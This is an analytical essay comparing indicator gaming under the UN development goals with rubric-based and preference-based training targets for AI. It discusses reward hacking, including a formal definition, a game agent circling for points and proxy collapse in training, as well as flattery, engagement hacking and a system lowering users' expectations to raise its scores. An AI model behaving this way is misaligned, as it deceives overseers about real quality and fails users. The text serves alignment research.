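# What indicator gaming under the development goals teaches about list-based objectives for AI

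## Development goals, objective lists and proxy gaming: the background

The Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations introduced in 2001, and the Sustainable Development Goals, which followed in 2015, are lists of things that governments agreed are good for people everywhere, such as enough food, schooling, clean water and survival past the age of five. Each list has targets and statistics for tracking them. Some AI developers similarly write down what a good answer should contain, have a second model score each answer against that list, and train the system towards higher scores. Other systems learn without a list, from people's choices between answers. In both cases, a number stands in for what people care about, and the number can rise while the thing itself stays the same or gets worse. Would an AI system given a list of goods to promote game that list more or less than it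 would game people's preferences?

The development goals are relevant to list-based objectives for AI because governments, aid agencies and statisticians have worked with lists of targets for twenty-five years, and researchers have recorded much of what went wrong.

### From a declaration to 234 indicators

World leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration, a statement of shared values and commitments, at the UN General Assembly in 2000. A year later the Secretary-General's plan for carrying it out, known as the Road Map, turned the declaration's section on development and poverty into eight goals. Each goal had one or more targets, most with a number and a deadline, and the targets had *indicators*, the statistics that track progress on an item on the list. The first version had 18 targets and 48 indicators, according to the UN Millennium Project's *Goals, targets and indicators*. Leaders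 committed to four more targets at a summit in 2005, and after some merging the framework had 21 targets and about 60 indicators.

The goal on schooling shows how the levels connect. The wording comes from the revised framework in the United Nations' *Indicators for monitoring the Millennium Development Goals* (2007), slightly shortened:

- Goal 2: achieve universal primary education.
- Target 2.A: by 2015, children everywhere, boys and girls alike, can complete a full course of primary schooling.
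- Indicator 2.1: net enrolment ratio in primary education.

The net enrolment ratio is the share of children of primary-school age who are enrolled in primary school. So the goal is education, the target is completing primary school, and the indicator measures enrolment. Two other indicators narrow this gap somewhat: the proportion of pupils starting first grade who reach the last grade of primary school, and the literacy rate among people aged 15 to 24.

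At first, the list was mainly a reporting tool. In an annex to the Road Map, the United Nations explained that its staff had met colleagues from the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the World Bank "in order to harmonize reporting" on several overlapping sets of commitments. The annex also hinted at wider uses, saying that a short, stable list would help countries set priorities and that clear numbers can trigger action. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013), a synthesis of eleven case studies of individual goals and targets, reports that by 2005 the Secretary-General was treating the goals as national planning targets and asking countries that already had poverty-reduction strategies to rewrite them to fit. The targets were poorly suited to national planning because their drafters had extrapolated them from global trends. The paper cites an estimate that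 the average African country would have needed growth of 7 per cent per head for fifteen years to halve poverty, a rate that only five countries had managed in the previous fifteen years.

This change of use matters more for gaming than the wording of any single target. People have little reason to manipulate a statistic in an annual report unless money or reputation depends on it.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which all 193 member states adopted in 2015, made the list much longer, with 17 goals and 169 targets covering the environment, inequality and institutions as well as poverty. A group of national statistical offices called the IAEG-SDGs had about nine months to choose the indicators. Its members first hoped for one indicator per target but gave that up because many targets had several parts that no single statistic could cover. According to the group's review of the decade, *Lessons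 from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), 165 indicators had an agreed method and regular data from at least half the countries in each relevant region as of November 2025. Another 61 had an agreed method but no regular data, and 8 were mixed. The total of 234 matches the UN's figure after its changes of March 2026. The official list, the United Nations' *SDG Indicators*, has 251 entries because thirteen indicators appear under more than one target.

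The longer list of targets in the Sustainable Development Goals leaves less out, but it is also vaguer. Only about 30 per cent of the 169 targets include a level to reach, according to the IAEG-SDGs. If a target has no level, it is hard to tell whether a country has met it or only appeared to.

### Two accounts of well-being, and two kinds of target

The choice between a list and people's preferences reflects an older disagreement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. On an objective-list account, well-being consists in having certain things that are valuable in themselves, whatever the person feels about them. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships as typical entries. The account explains why it can be bad for someone to miss out on a good they never thought to want. But somebody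 has to decide what goes on the list and when it may override a person who disagrees with it. The development goals are lists of this sort in practice, since schooling counts as a benefit even for a child who would rather stay at home. They owe much to the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on what people are able to do and be.

A preference-based account of well-being (philosophers often say "desire theory") holds that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On this view, nothing is good for you unless you desire it, so you have the final say about your own life. Its defenders disagree over whether the desires that count are those shown in people's actual choices, those they have for their lives as a whole, or those they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think. The account respects the individual, but it has trouble explaining how an unexpected thing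 can be good for someone, and it must also account for people who want what harms them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an AI system that follows revealed preferences, doing what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, from one that serves their interest by doing what is objectively best for them.

Each account has a rough counterpart in how developers train language models. An *objective-list target* is a list of items that count as good whether or not the person concerned asks for them. It may be a set of written principles or a *rubric*, a weighted checklist of criteria. A rubric for a medical question might give points for the correct diagnosis and for advice on when to go to hospital, and deduct points for an invented dose. A *preference-based target* is defined by what people choose, approve or say they want. Typically, human raters pick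 the better of two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will like.

The counterparts are only rough. The rater is usually not the person who asked the question, so the target measures how much one person likes an answer meant for someone else. A rubric also reflects the preferences of whoever wrote it. And a developer can use a checklist because it is easy to inspect, without holding any particular view about well-being.

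Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant built on desire satisfaction "may be more easily directed towards spurious objectives" than one built on an objective list. They make this claim in one sentence and don't test it, though the surrounding discussion gives some reasons for it. Preferences can be inconsistent, users cannot always put them into words, and an assistant in daily contact with a person may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Flattery does not change a written list. On the other hand, a person comparing two answers can object to a fault that no list-writer foresaw, while a fixed list has gaps that a system in training can find and keep using. Argument alone will not settle which of these considerations matters more.

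### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tend to fail once officials rely on them to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*).

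Campbell's law dates from the same decade. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more heavily decisions rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's claim that the number stops being informative, because it means the schools or clinics being measured also get worse.

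In AI research the corresponding term is *reward hacking*. A *proxy* is any measured quantity that stands in for what is really valued, and reward hacking happens when a system that optimises an imperfect proxy ends up doing poorly by the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write *J* for the total reward that a way of behaving can expect to earn. The proxy and the true goal are *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving, *a* and *b*, for which

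$$J_{\text{proxy}}(a) < J_{\text{proxy}}(b) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(a) > J_{\text{true}}(b).$$

Moving from *a* to *b* then counts as progress but is a loss. The definition applies whenever such a move is possible, even if a given training run never makes it.

Their example, a useful small model of a list-based target, is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point. If the owner lists only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the listed score and lower the true one. If the owner lists only the attic, the proxy is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the list and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. In this example, omissions do no harm as long as the omitted rooms together are not worth more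 than any single listed room. A complete list can also fail if its weights are wrong. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the list gives each of them 1, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom (2 on the list, 2.5 in truth) over the kitchen (1 on the list, 3 in truth).

When Skalse and colleagues go beyond such small cases and allow every possible way of behaving, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviour exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant and so ranks nothing. Nearly every rubric and nearly every model of human preferences fails that test, so the definition can't be used to tell which of them is worse.

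Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered the earlier definition too restrictive for this reason and proposed one that uses ordinary behaviour as a baseline. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under that behaviour, and it is hacked if optimising it leaves the true goal worse off than the ordinary behaviour did. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally, but a system trained to maximise it made total commuting time worse than before training. A proxy can meet this standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on it to prove that a corrected reward is no longer hackable.

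The test from Laidlaw and colleagues is a little too lenient for the development record. If a country's enrolment doubled but its children learned no more than before, it would pass the test because nobody was worse off, yet most people would say that the indicator was misleading. *Proxy gaming* is a broader term for raising a proxy in response to a reward for it, while what the proxy stands for stays the same or falls.

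### Four things that go by the name of gaming

An indicator can diverge from its goal in at least four ways. Critics of targets often call all of them "gaming", but *distortion* is a better word because it leaves open whether anyone meant to exploit the indicator.

*False reporting* is the simplest form of indicator gaming. A clinic records vaccinations that it never gave, so the reported figure rises while actual coverage stays the same. A close parallel in AI is reward tampering, where a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking.

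In *diverted effort*, the reported figure is true, but effort goes into raising it at the expense of the wider goal. For example, a ministry fills primary schools because donors look at enrolment, and teaching suffers. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarise a case study of the schooling goal, which found that the enrolment target displaced much of an earlier international programme that had included the quality of education, adult literacy and secondary schooling. This is gaming even if the officials are not cynical, because they respond to the reward attached to the count and the wider goal gains nothing or loses.

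A *poor measure* can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. The Millennium Development Goals tracked maternal health mainly by the maternal mortality ratio, which is hard to measure, and analysts responded to the thin data with increasingly complex statistical models. A country's figure might be badly wrong even if every official had acted honestly.

Finally, a measure can *redefine the goal*. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call this a knowledge effect and distinguish it from the incentives that targets create. Their clearest case is gender equality. The 1995 Beijing conference on women had treated it as a matter of power across many parts of life, but under the Millennium Goals many people in development came to equate it with equal numbers of girls and boys in school. Even with accurate figures and sincere effort, they lost the wider idea that might have helped someone notice that the figures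 were not enough. A developer who starts to describe a rubric score as "the quality of the medical advice" is beginning to redefine the goal in the same way.

Only false reporting and diverted effort are gaming in the strict sense, because they are the only cases in which someone pushes the number up to earn a reward. An auditor who caught every false report would still miss diverted effort, poor measures and redefined goals. Similarly, a model that never exploited its rubric could still do harm if the rubric measured the wrong thing.

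Comparing governments with language models also assumes that both respond to a score, but the strength of their responses differs greatly. Governments respond to indicators weakly and slowly, through budgets, lobbying and elections, and sometimes hardly at all. Halving hunger was a Millennium target, yet the share of donor countries' sector aid that went to agriculture fell from an average of 7 per cent in 1995–2000 to 5 per cent in 2001–2006. In training, each step adjusts the model towards whatever scored higher. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some plots, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed. A distortion that appeared under the mild pressure of the development goals is therefore a reason to watch for the same problem in training,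 but the absence of gaming by governments is little evidence that an optimiser would not game the same indicator. Other differences make governments more vulnerable. A ministry, unlike a single model in training, contains thousands of people with their own reasons to distort a figure. Developers can also stop a run and rewrite the rubric, while most of the Millennium targets stood until 2015.

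## Choosing the items: the capability approach and the case against preferences

Anyone who writes an objective-list target needs a reason to use a list, since asking people what they want and giving them that would be simpler. In development work, the reason often comes from the *capability approach*, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, began developing it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later gave it a list of items. Both hold that preferences can't be the only measure of well-being. They disagree about whether philosophers should draw up a list, and this affects how someone could game the result.

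### The argument from adaptive preferences

An *adaptive preference* is a preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor circumstances. The argument against relying on preferences goes like this:

1. What people want depends partly on what they think they can get.
2. People who have gone without something for a long time therefore often stop asking for it.
3. So a person can have most of her preferences satisfied while she is hungry, ill or badly housed.
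4. Her life is still going badly, so satisfied preferences cannot be the whole standard for how well a life goes.

The social theorist Jon Elster described the psychology behind this in 1983, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought the change happens unconsciously, as a way to escape the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen likewise wrote that practical possibility affects "what we dare to desire". He described a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill but still ranks high on desire-fulfilment because she has learned to want only what is realistic. Self-reports can shift too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who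 declare, and believe, that their health is fine.

Sen also showed that a planner trying to make people equally satisfied could give more to those who need less help. For example, an able-bodied person who is hard to please would get more than a disabled person who is easily pleased (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Capability Approach*, 2011).

There is evidence that deprivation lowers people's wants, but it is patchy. Tania Burchardt analysed the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born that year, and found that their aspirations depended on their socio-economic background. Past deprivation also strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. David Clark, writing about development studies, thought the available evidence gave the adaptation argument only limited support and was hard to interpret. Burchardt's result could also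 have another explanation, since a teenager from a poor family may want to stay at school as much as anyone but feel obliged to bring in wages.

Even if its premises are true, the argument doesn't show that a list should replace preferences, because one could instead count only people's informed preferences. Gabriel objects that somebody would then have to decide which of people's actual preferences count, and that a rational, well-informed person can still want things that harm them.

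Using adaptive preferences to argue for a list is also somewhat circular. Elster's definition refers only to how a preference forms, so it requires no prior view of what is good for people. But it can cover harmless adjustments, such as a mediocre pianist losing interest in a concert career. The philosopher Serene Khader therefore defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and that we don't think the person would have formed in better conditions. Nussbaum applies the term to people who do not want items on her list because injustice, ignorance or habit has deformed their preferences. Anyone who uses Khader's or Nussbaum's definition already needs a rough idea of what belongs on the list.

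The score on a preference-based target can rise because people get more of what they want or because they come to want less. A government that judged clinics by patient satisfaction would see good scores in districts where patients expected little, even if nobody was manipulating anything. Satisfaction would be a poor measure there, but the clinics would not be gaming it. A clinic that raised its score by lowering patients' expectations would be, and an AI system could lower its users' expectations in the same way.

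### Who may call a preference adapted?

Calling a person's preference adapted means setting aside her own view of her life, which looks paternalistic. The judgement is also easy to get wrong. Khader, whom Robeyns follows here, warns of three mistakes. An observer may treat an external obstacle as a state of mind, for instance by concluding that a woman accepts violence when in fact she knows that the police would do nothing. An observer may also misread a trade-off, since a mother who eats last may want food as much as anyone but want even more for her children to eat. Finally, an observer may fail to recognise a way of flourishing that is common in another culture or class.

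Some defenders of preferences go further and deny that the usual examples involve adapted preferences. In their view, deprived people put up with conditions they don't prefer, and would choose something else if they knew about it and could get it. One of Nussbaum's cases can be read both ways. After a consciousness-raising programme, women who had tolerated poor conditions began protesting to their local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences. But perhaps the women had wanted these things all along and only needed to learn that they could ask. In that case, their preferences were sound, and the mistake was to infer them from what the women said and did. A developer training a model on preferences would still risk the same mistake, because the developer can only infer preferences from what people say and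 do.

Many people also hesitate to call such preferences defective. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, asked about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she is. The respondents may be wrong, but a list-writer who dismisses such attitudes as irrational can't assume that the public agrees.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies to the charge of paternalism partly by separating the justification of a list from its enforcement. She thinks a good argument can justify the same basic entitlements everywhere and help persuade governments to adopt them, but that it doesn't license outsiders to intervene. She adds that anyone who respects different ways of life is already committed to some fixed principles, such as freedom of religion and speech.

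Khader's answer is more practical. A development worker who suspects that people's preferences have adapted should first work out with them how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If this confirms the suspicion, they can look for a strategy for change together. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township. This approach suits small projects better than national statistics. The LibreTexts chapter explains that researchers with a large data set can check whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender, but can't always remove the effects of adaptation from the data.

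### Capability and functioning

The main protection against paternalism is to give people options and let them choose. Sen illustrates the idea with two people who eat equally little, one because she is fasting and the other because she is starving. A *functioning* is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses that freedom. Neither person is well nourished, but the one who is fasting has the capability to be, because she could choose to eat.

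Nussbaum applies the distinction to voting. Some Amish believers in the United States think it wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. A target of "everyone can vote" therefore respects them in a way that a target of "everyone votes" does not.

The freedom has to be real, however. A woman may have the legal right to vote but lack the freedom to do so because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station with no transport, or would risk violence by going. For some people, functionings are the better aim. Families and governments should make sure that an infant or a person with advanced dementia is actually well nourished, even though neither can choose to be.

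In the capability approach, *conversion factors* are the things that affect how much capability a person gets from a resource. The standard example is a bicycle. How much it helps a woman get around depends on whether she is fit and has learned to ride (personal factors), whether her society allows women to cycle (a social factor) and whether there are decent roads (an environmental factor).

This gives a general reason to be wary of targets that count resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resources are reliable proxies for people's opportunities only if everyone has the same power to convert them. Suppose a ministry hands out bicycles and reports the total. A bicycle counts the same whether or not the recipient can ride it, so the ministry has no reason to build roads or challenge a ban on women cycling. Counting functionings is better, but it doesn't remove the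 problem. Nussbaum points out that where custom discourages women from studying, women usually need more resources than men to become literate. A ministry rewarded for each new reader would do best by teaching men.

A checklist can also miss conflicts between capabilities. A low-skilled single parent in a country without decent social provision could take a job with long hours and feed her children, or stay at home and look after them properly, but not both. An assessor who went through the items one by one could tick both "able to hold a job" and "able to care for one's children". The assessor needs to know which combinations of functionings are open to her.

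Capabilities are usually harder to observe than functionings, and aiming at them can bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. If a girl has a real chance to stay at school but leaves because she grew up believing that school is not for girls, an assessor who respects her choice will record no problem. Officials could also excuse a half-empty school by saying that places were available and families chose not to take them.

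### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum argues that Sen's approach can't guide a just society without a definite list. Hers has ten entries:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault and choice in reproduction
- senses, imagination and thought, supported by an adequate education
- emotions, including attachments to other people
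- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and question one's own plan of life
- affiliation, which covers social life and being treated with equal dignity
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, both political (such as taking part in politics) and material (such as holding property and seeking work on equal terms).

Nussbaum argues that a just society guarantees everyone at least a threshold level of each capability, and that a society that neglects one to promote the rest has failed its citizens. Scoring a society this way is very different from adding up points, and it changes when an item can safely be left off the list. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, an owner could safely leave off a room if it was worth little compared with the listed rooms. For Nussbaum, it is never safe to leave off a capability that really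 is central, because doing well on the other nine can't compensate for failing on the tenth.

Nussbaum's main argument for having a list is that "freedom" is too vague a goal, because some freedoms limit others. Rich people's freedom to make large political donations makes a poor person's vote worth less, and a firm's freedom to pollute restricts other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Somebody has to decide which freedoms matter most, and Nussbaum doesn't think preferences can settle it. Motorcyclists might pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, so a policy based on willingness to pay would protect the less important right.

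She also sees a danger in letting each society choose the items. Many traditional ideas of justice have treated women as second-class citizens, so a list drawn from those traditions could leave out what women lack. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and notes that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant women many of the functions on her list.

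Nussbaum's list is fixed only in the sense that a government cannot drop an item just because its citizens don't ask for it. She has changed the list over time, expects to change it again, and words the entries abstractly so that each country can work out the details. Other writers sometimes treat it as firmer than she does. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, read her as allowing additions but no removals, yet her 2003 article explicitly mentions deletion.

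### Sen's refusal and Robeyns's criteria

Sen uses lists, and he helped to design the health and education measures in the United Nations' *Human Development Reports*. But he rejects one "pre-determined canonical list" that theorists write without public discussion. Sen (2004) argues in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or judging human rights, and need public reasoning to choose and weigh the relevant ones each time. A final list for every purpose would also leave out what societies later learn.

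For Sen, the capabilities that count are those people "have reason to value". The phrase gives weight to what people value without accepting every want as it stands, but it is unclear how much say it gives them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, readers have taken it to mean what a person has reasoned to be valuable, what she would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is valuable whatever she thinks. The first reading is much closer to a preference-based standard than the last, which is close to an objective list. Sen has never explained in detail how a public should select capabilities.

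Robeyns tried to fill this gap in a 2003 article on gender inequality. Like Sen, she rejected a definitive list, and she proposed five criteria for drawing up a list for a particular purpose. Its makers should state the list explicitly and defend it, justify the method that produced it, and choose a level of abstraction that suits the context. If they want to use it for data or policy, they should first draw up an ideal list and then a practical version that allows for missing data and political limits. Finally, the list should include everything important and no entry that reduces to another.

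Her own list is quite similar to Nussbaum's. A commentator in the notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* suspects that their methods also differ little in practice, since both philosophers put proposals to educated audiences, get feedback and revise. Byskov (2017) argues in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* that dividing the task between philosophers and the public is counterproductive when people apply the approach. Elsewhere, Byskov counts at least fourteen methods for choosing capabilities, some of which mix philosophical argument with consultation.

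### How fixed and open lists can be gamed

This dispute over who has the authority to choose the items also affects gaming. A definite list gives everyone a stable target, so outsiders can compare one year with the next, and a government doing badly on girls' education can't drop it from the list. But stability also gives anyone who wants to exploit the list time to find its gaps.

Nussbaum's list has some protection from gaming because entries such as "senses, imagination and thought" are too abstract to have a figure that anyone could inflate. But a country has to make an entry more specific before it can track progress, and its government could choose a statistic that is easy to improve, such as the enrolment ratio. That would lower the standard for meeting the entry without changing the list.

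Whoever controls the revision of an open list can also drop an item that is going badly, or replace it with an easier one, without falsifying any data. Sen relies on public scrutiny to prevent this, so the protection is only as good as the public debate. Even an honest process can go wrong. Robeyns points out that a group brought up to have low ambitions may leave a capability off its own list because it seems out of reach, which is the same problem that led Sen to reject preferences as the standard.

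On the other hand, people can repair an open list. If classrooms fill up and children still don't learn to read, the next version can include reading. Much depends on whether the people whose performance is measured also control the revisions. Robeyns's criteria help because it is harder to weaken a list quietly if every change needs a public defence. Her two-stage procedure seems especially useful, because people are less likely to forget that "enrolment" on the practical list is only a stand-in if "a good education" stays on the ideal list beside it.

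### Capabilities as a target for AI

AI researchers have mostly used these ideas to define what it means for a system to benefit someone, and have said less about how a system might game that definition. Gabriel uses Sen's point about adaptation as one of several objections to AI that follows revealed preferences. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they wrongly believe they are entitled to no more, so a system that learned from their choices could perpetuate past discrimination.

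Gabriel then considers AI that promotes people's well-being, understood as goods such as health, security, education, relationships and self-worth. Such a system would not help people harm themselves, and there is fairly wide agreement about the core goods. But it would still need principles for trading off one person's interests against another's, and for deciding whether future people and animals count. Gabriel discusses proxies in connection with AI that follows instructions, giving the example of a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Gabriel doesn't raise the same worry about well-being, although a developer would have to turn well-being into something measurable before training a system to promote it.

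London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a formal model. For a person *i*, let $x_i$ be the resources she uses, $c_i$ her personal characteristics, $s_i$ the relevant conditions in her society and $f$ a way of using the resources. Her functionings are then

$$b_i = f(x_i; s_i, c_i).$$

Her freedom $Q_i$ is the set of all the combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing different resources from those accessible to her, $\mathcal{X}_i$, and different ways of using them, $\mathcal{F}$:

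$$Q_i = \{\, f(x_i; s_i, c_i) : x_i \in \mathcal{X}_i,\ f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}.$$

The conversion factors are $c_i$ and $s_i$. An AI system is one more resource. Suppose an older woman buys a voice assistant to help with her shopping. If it can't understand her speech, or no shop delivers to her area, owning it doesn't let her do anything new. A developer who counted sales would count it as a success even though $Q_i$ had not grown. London and Heidari also reject the usual practice of putting everything a person values on a single scale. Like Nussbaum, they think people have a claim to reach a minimum in each of several areas of life.

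The model makes clear what a benefit would be, but it would be hard to use as a reward. $Q_i$ includes things a person could do but never does, so a record of her behaviour can't fully reveal it. London and Heidari say they don't intend the model for automated compliance checks, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. They set out to classify coercion, deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism, but not the gaming of a measure of benefit.

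Ratti and Graves want to help people audit medical AI. They think general principles such as autonomy and justice are too hard to translate into the daily work of engineers. Instead, they propose identifying which of Nussbaum's central capabilities a tool affects, and then examining the conversion factors that determine whether it helps or harms. For a tool that predicts how a disease will progress, the relevant capability is health, and an auditor would look at what a patient needs to benefit from the prediction. Ratti and Graves are not proposing a score for training, but examining conversion factors would make it harder for a tool to pass an audit if it works well on paper but not for the patients in question.

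Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, are closer to Sen. They argue that the communities an AI project affects should define the capabilities it ought to serve and take part throughout. They are wary of judging a project by total utility, because it can raise the total and pass as progress while seriously harming a minority. That is a warning about distortion, though they don't discuss systems that exploit a measure.

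Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that many fairness measures in machine learning resemble measures of resources and so overlook differences between people, including disability. Lundgard also asks whether the public can understand and verify a given measure of justice. That question matters for gaming too, because a measure that accounts for each person's circumstances may be a better guide to her life but may also be harder for outsiders to check.

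Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) give gaming more attention in *Positive Alignment*. The researchers, who come from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI developers to aim at human flourishing as well as preventing harm. They worry about preference-based training because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They also point out that a system can satisfy a growing checklist of constraints and still flatter people or state falsehoods confidently. They hope to reduce failures such as "engagement hacking", and they treat gaming mainly as a fault of existing methods that a better aim might correct.

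Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training models towards flourishing would lead them away from faults like flattery without a separate rule for each one. But they also want developers to write definitions of flourishing into evaluations, and if developers then train models to do well on those evaluations, the scores become proxies too. They want users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means, which protects people from having someone else's values imposed on them, but a user who prefers flattery to truth could then choose a system that flatters.

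## What the list leaves out: diverted effort under the Millennium Goals

A list of goods always leaves something out, and rewarding progress on the listed items can draw money and attention away from the rest. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr of the New School and Alicia Ely Yamin of Harvard set up the Power of Numbers project, the most thorough attempt to find out whether the Millennium Goals did this. In eleven case studies, the researchers asked where each target came from, how it affected priorities and budgets, how it changed people's thinking about the problem, and which other indicators might have worked better. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues assume that indicators create incentives by acting as performance standards and also redefine the goal itself (the knowledge effect).

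The project's evidence is limited to donors, international agencies and global debates, and the researchers didn't try to establish what happened in particular countries. They judged the goals against human rights and human development, so they were looking specifically for lost political aims. They also couldn't observe a world without the goals, in which the omitted aims might have been neglected anyway.

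### Aims that dropped out

In the 1990s, governments agreed on long programmes of action at UN conferences on education, women, population, food and other subjects. The UN's Road Map said the Millennium Goals should not undercut or replace those programmes, but the case studies found that the Goals often did.

The schooling goal displaced much of the broader programme that governments had endorsed at Jomtien, Thailand, in 1990. Unterhalter (2014), in *Measuring Education for the Millennium Development Goals*, adds that the narrow targets made education less useful for the other goals. Goods on a list often depend on goods that are not on it. For example, the earlier food programme had treated women's lack of education as one of the root causes of child malnutrition.

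The gender goal sidelined all but one of the 13 points in the platform from the Beijing conference on women. Women's political participation appeared only as an indicator, under a target about schooling. The 1994 Cairo conference had agreed on a broad programme of sexual and reproductive health and rights, but the maternal health goal at first had only one target, to cut the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters. The UN added a target on access to reproductive health care in 2005, after much lobbying.

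Díaz-Martínez and Gibbons (2014), in *The Questionable Power of the Millennium Development Goal to Reduce Child Mortality*, argue that the child mortality goal narrowed the child-health agenda in the same way. One of its three indicators was the proportion of children immunised against measles, a disease that caused only about 4 per cent of deaths under the age of five. Díaz-Martínez and Gibbons suspect that the UN chose it because measles vaccination is comparatively easy. But measles may kill few children because so many have been vaccinated, which weakens the 4 per cent figure as evidence for their argument. The other two indicators were the death rates for infants and for children under five, which count deaths from every cause, so a country couldn't do well on the goal through measles vaccination alone.

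Some aims disappeared because they were hard to measure. The Millennium Declaration had included promoting democracy and free media, protecting minorities and migrants, and combating violence against women. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues explain that, with very few exceptions, the drafters of the goals accepted only targets with an agreed indicator and robust data. Malcolm Langford and Inga Winkler, who wrote the case study on water and sanitation, object that a subject may lack data because governments have neglected it, in which case the rule makes the neglect worse.

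### Where the aid went

The project's main quantitative evidence is about aid. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues calculated how donor countries divided the bilateral aid that they had assigned to particular sectors:

| Share of donors' sector aid | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sectors, total | 43% | 57% | 55% |
| of which education | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| of which health, apart from HIV | 6% | 8% | 6% |
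| of which HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| of which water and sanitation | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Economic infrastructure and services | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| Agriculture | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| of which food crops | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Aid shifted towards the social sectors as a whole, but not towards education, general health care and water, which the goals covered in detail. Those three together received 26 per cent of aid before the goals and 25 per cent in 2007–2011. The social sectors' share rose by twelve percentage points, while the share for economic infrastructure, which the goals mostly ignored, fell by ten. HIV accounts for about half of the social sectors' gain, and the rest went to social programmes that the table doesn't show separately.

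Being on the list was not enough to attract money. Despite the hunger target, food crops never received even 1 per cent of aid. The project calls hunger and employment "poor cousins" because the income target, which fell under the same poverty goal, overshadowed them. Nicoli Nattrass argues that, for HIV, existing support mainly influenced the list rather than the reverse. Activists had already begun a worldwide campaign, and the head of the UN's AIDS agency made sure the disease was included, then used the goal to raise more support.

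The neglected sectors received less than a proportionate share of the growth in aid, but their funding did not fall over the whole period. Total sector aid more than doubled after inflation, so aid for agriculture rose from about $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion a year even though its share fell.

### "Cities Without Slums"

The slum target went wrong in another way, because its publicity described a different aim from its text. In 1999, the World Bank and the UN agency now called UN-Habitat founded Cities Alliance, which encouraged governments to upgrade informal settlements. Under the slogan "Cities Without Slums", it planned to improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers by 2020. The UN General Assembly adopted that figure in 2000, citing the slogan, and the figure became a Millennium target a year later.

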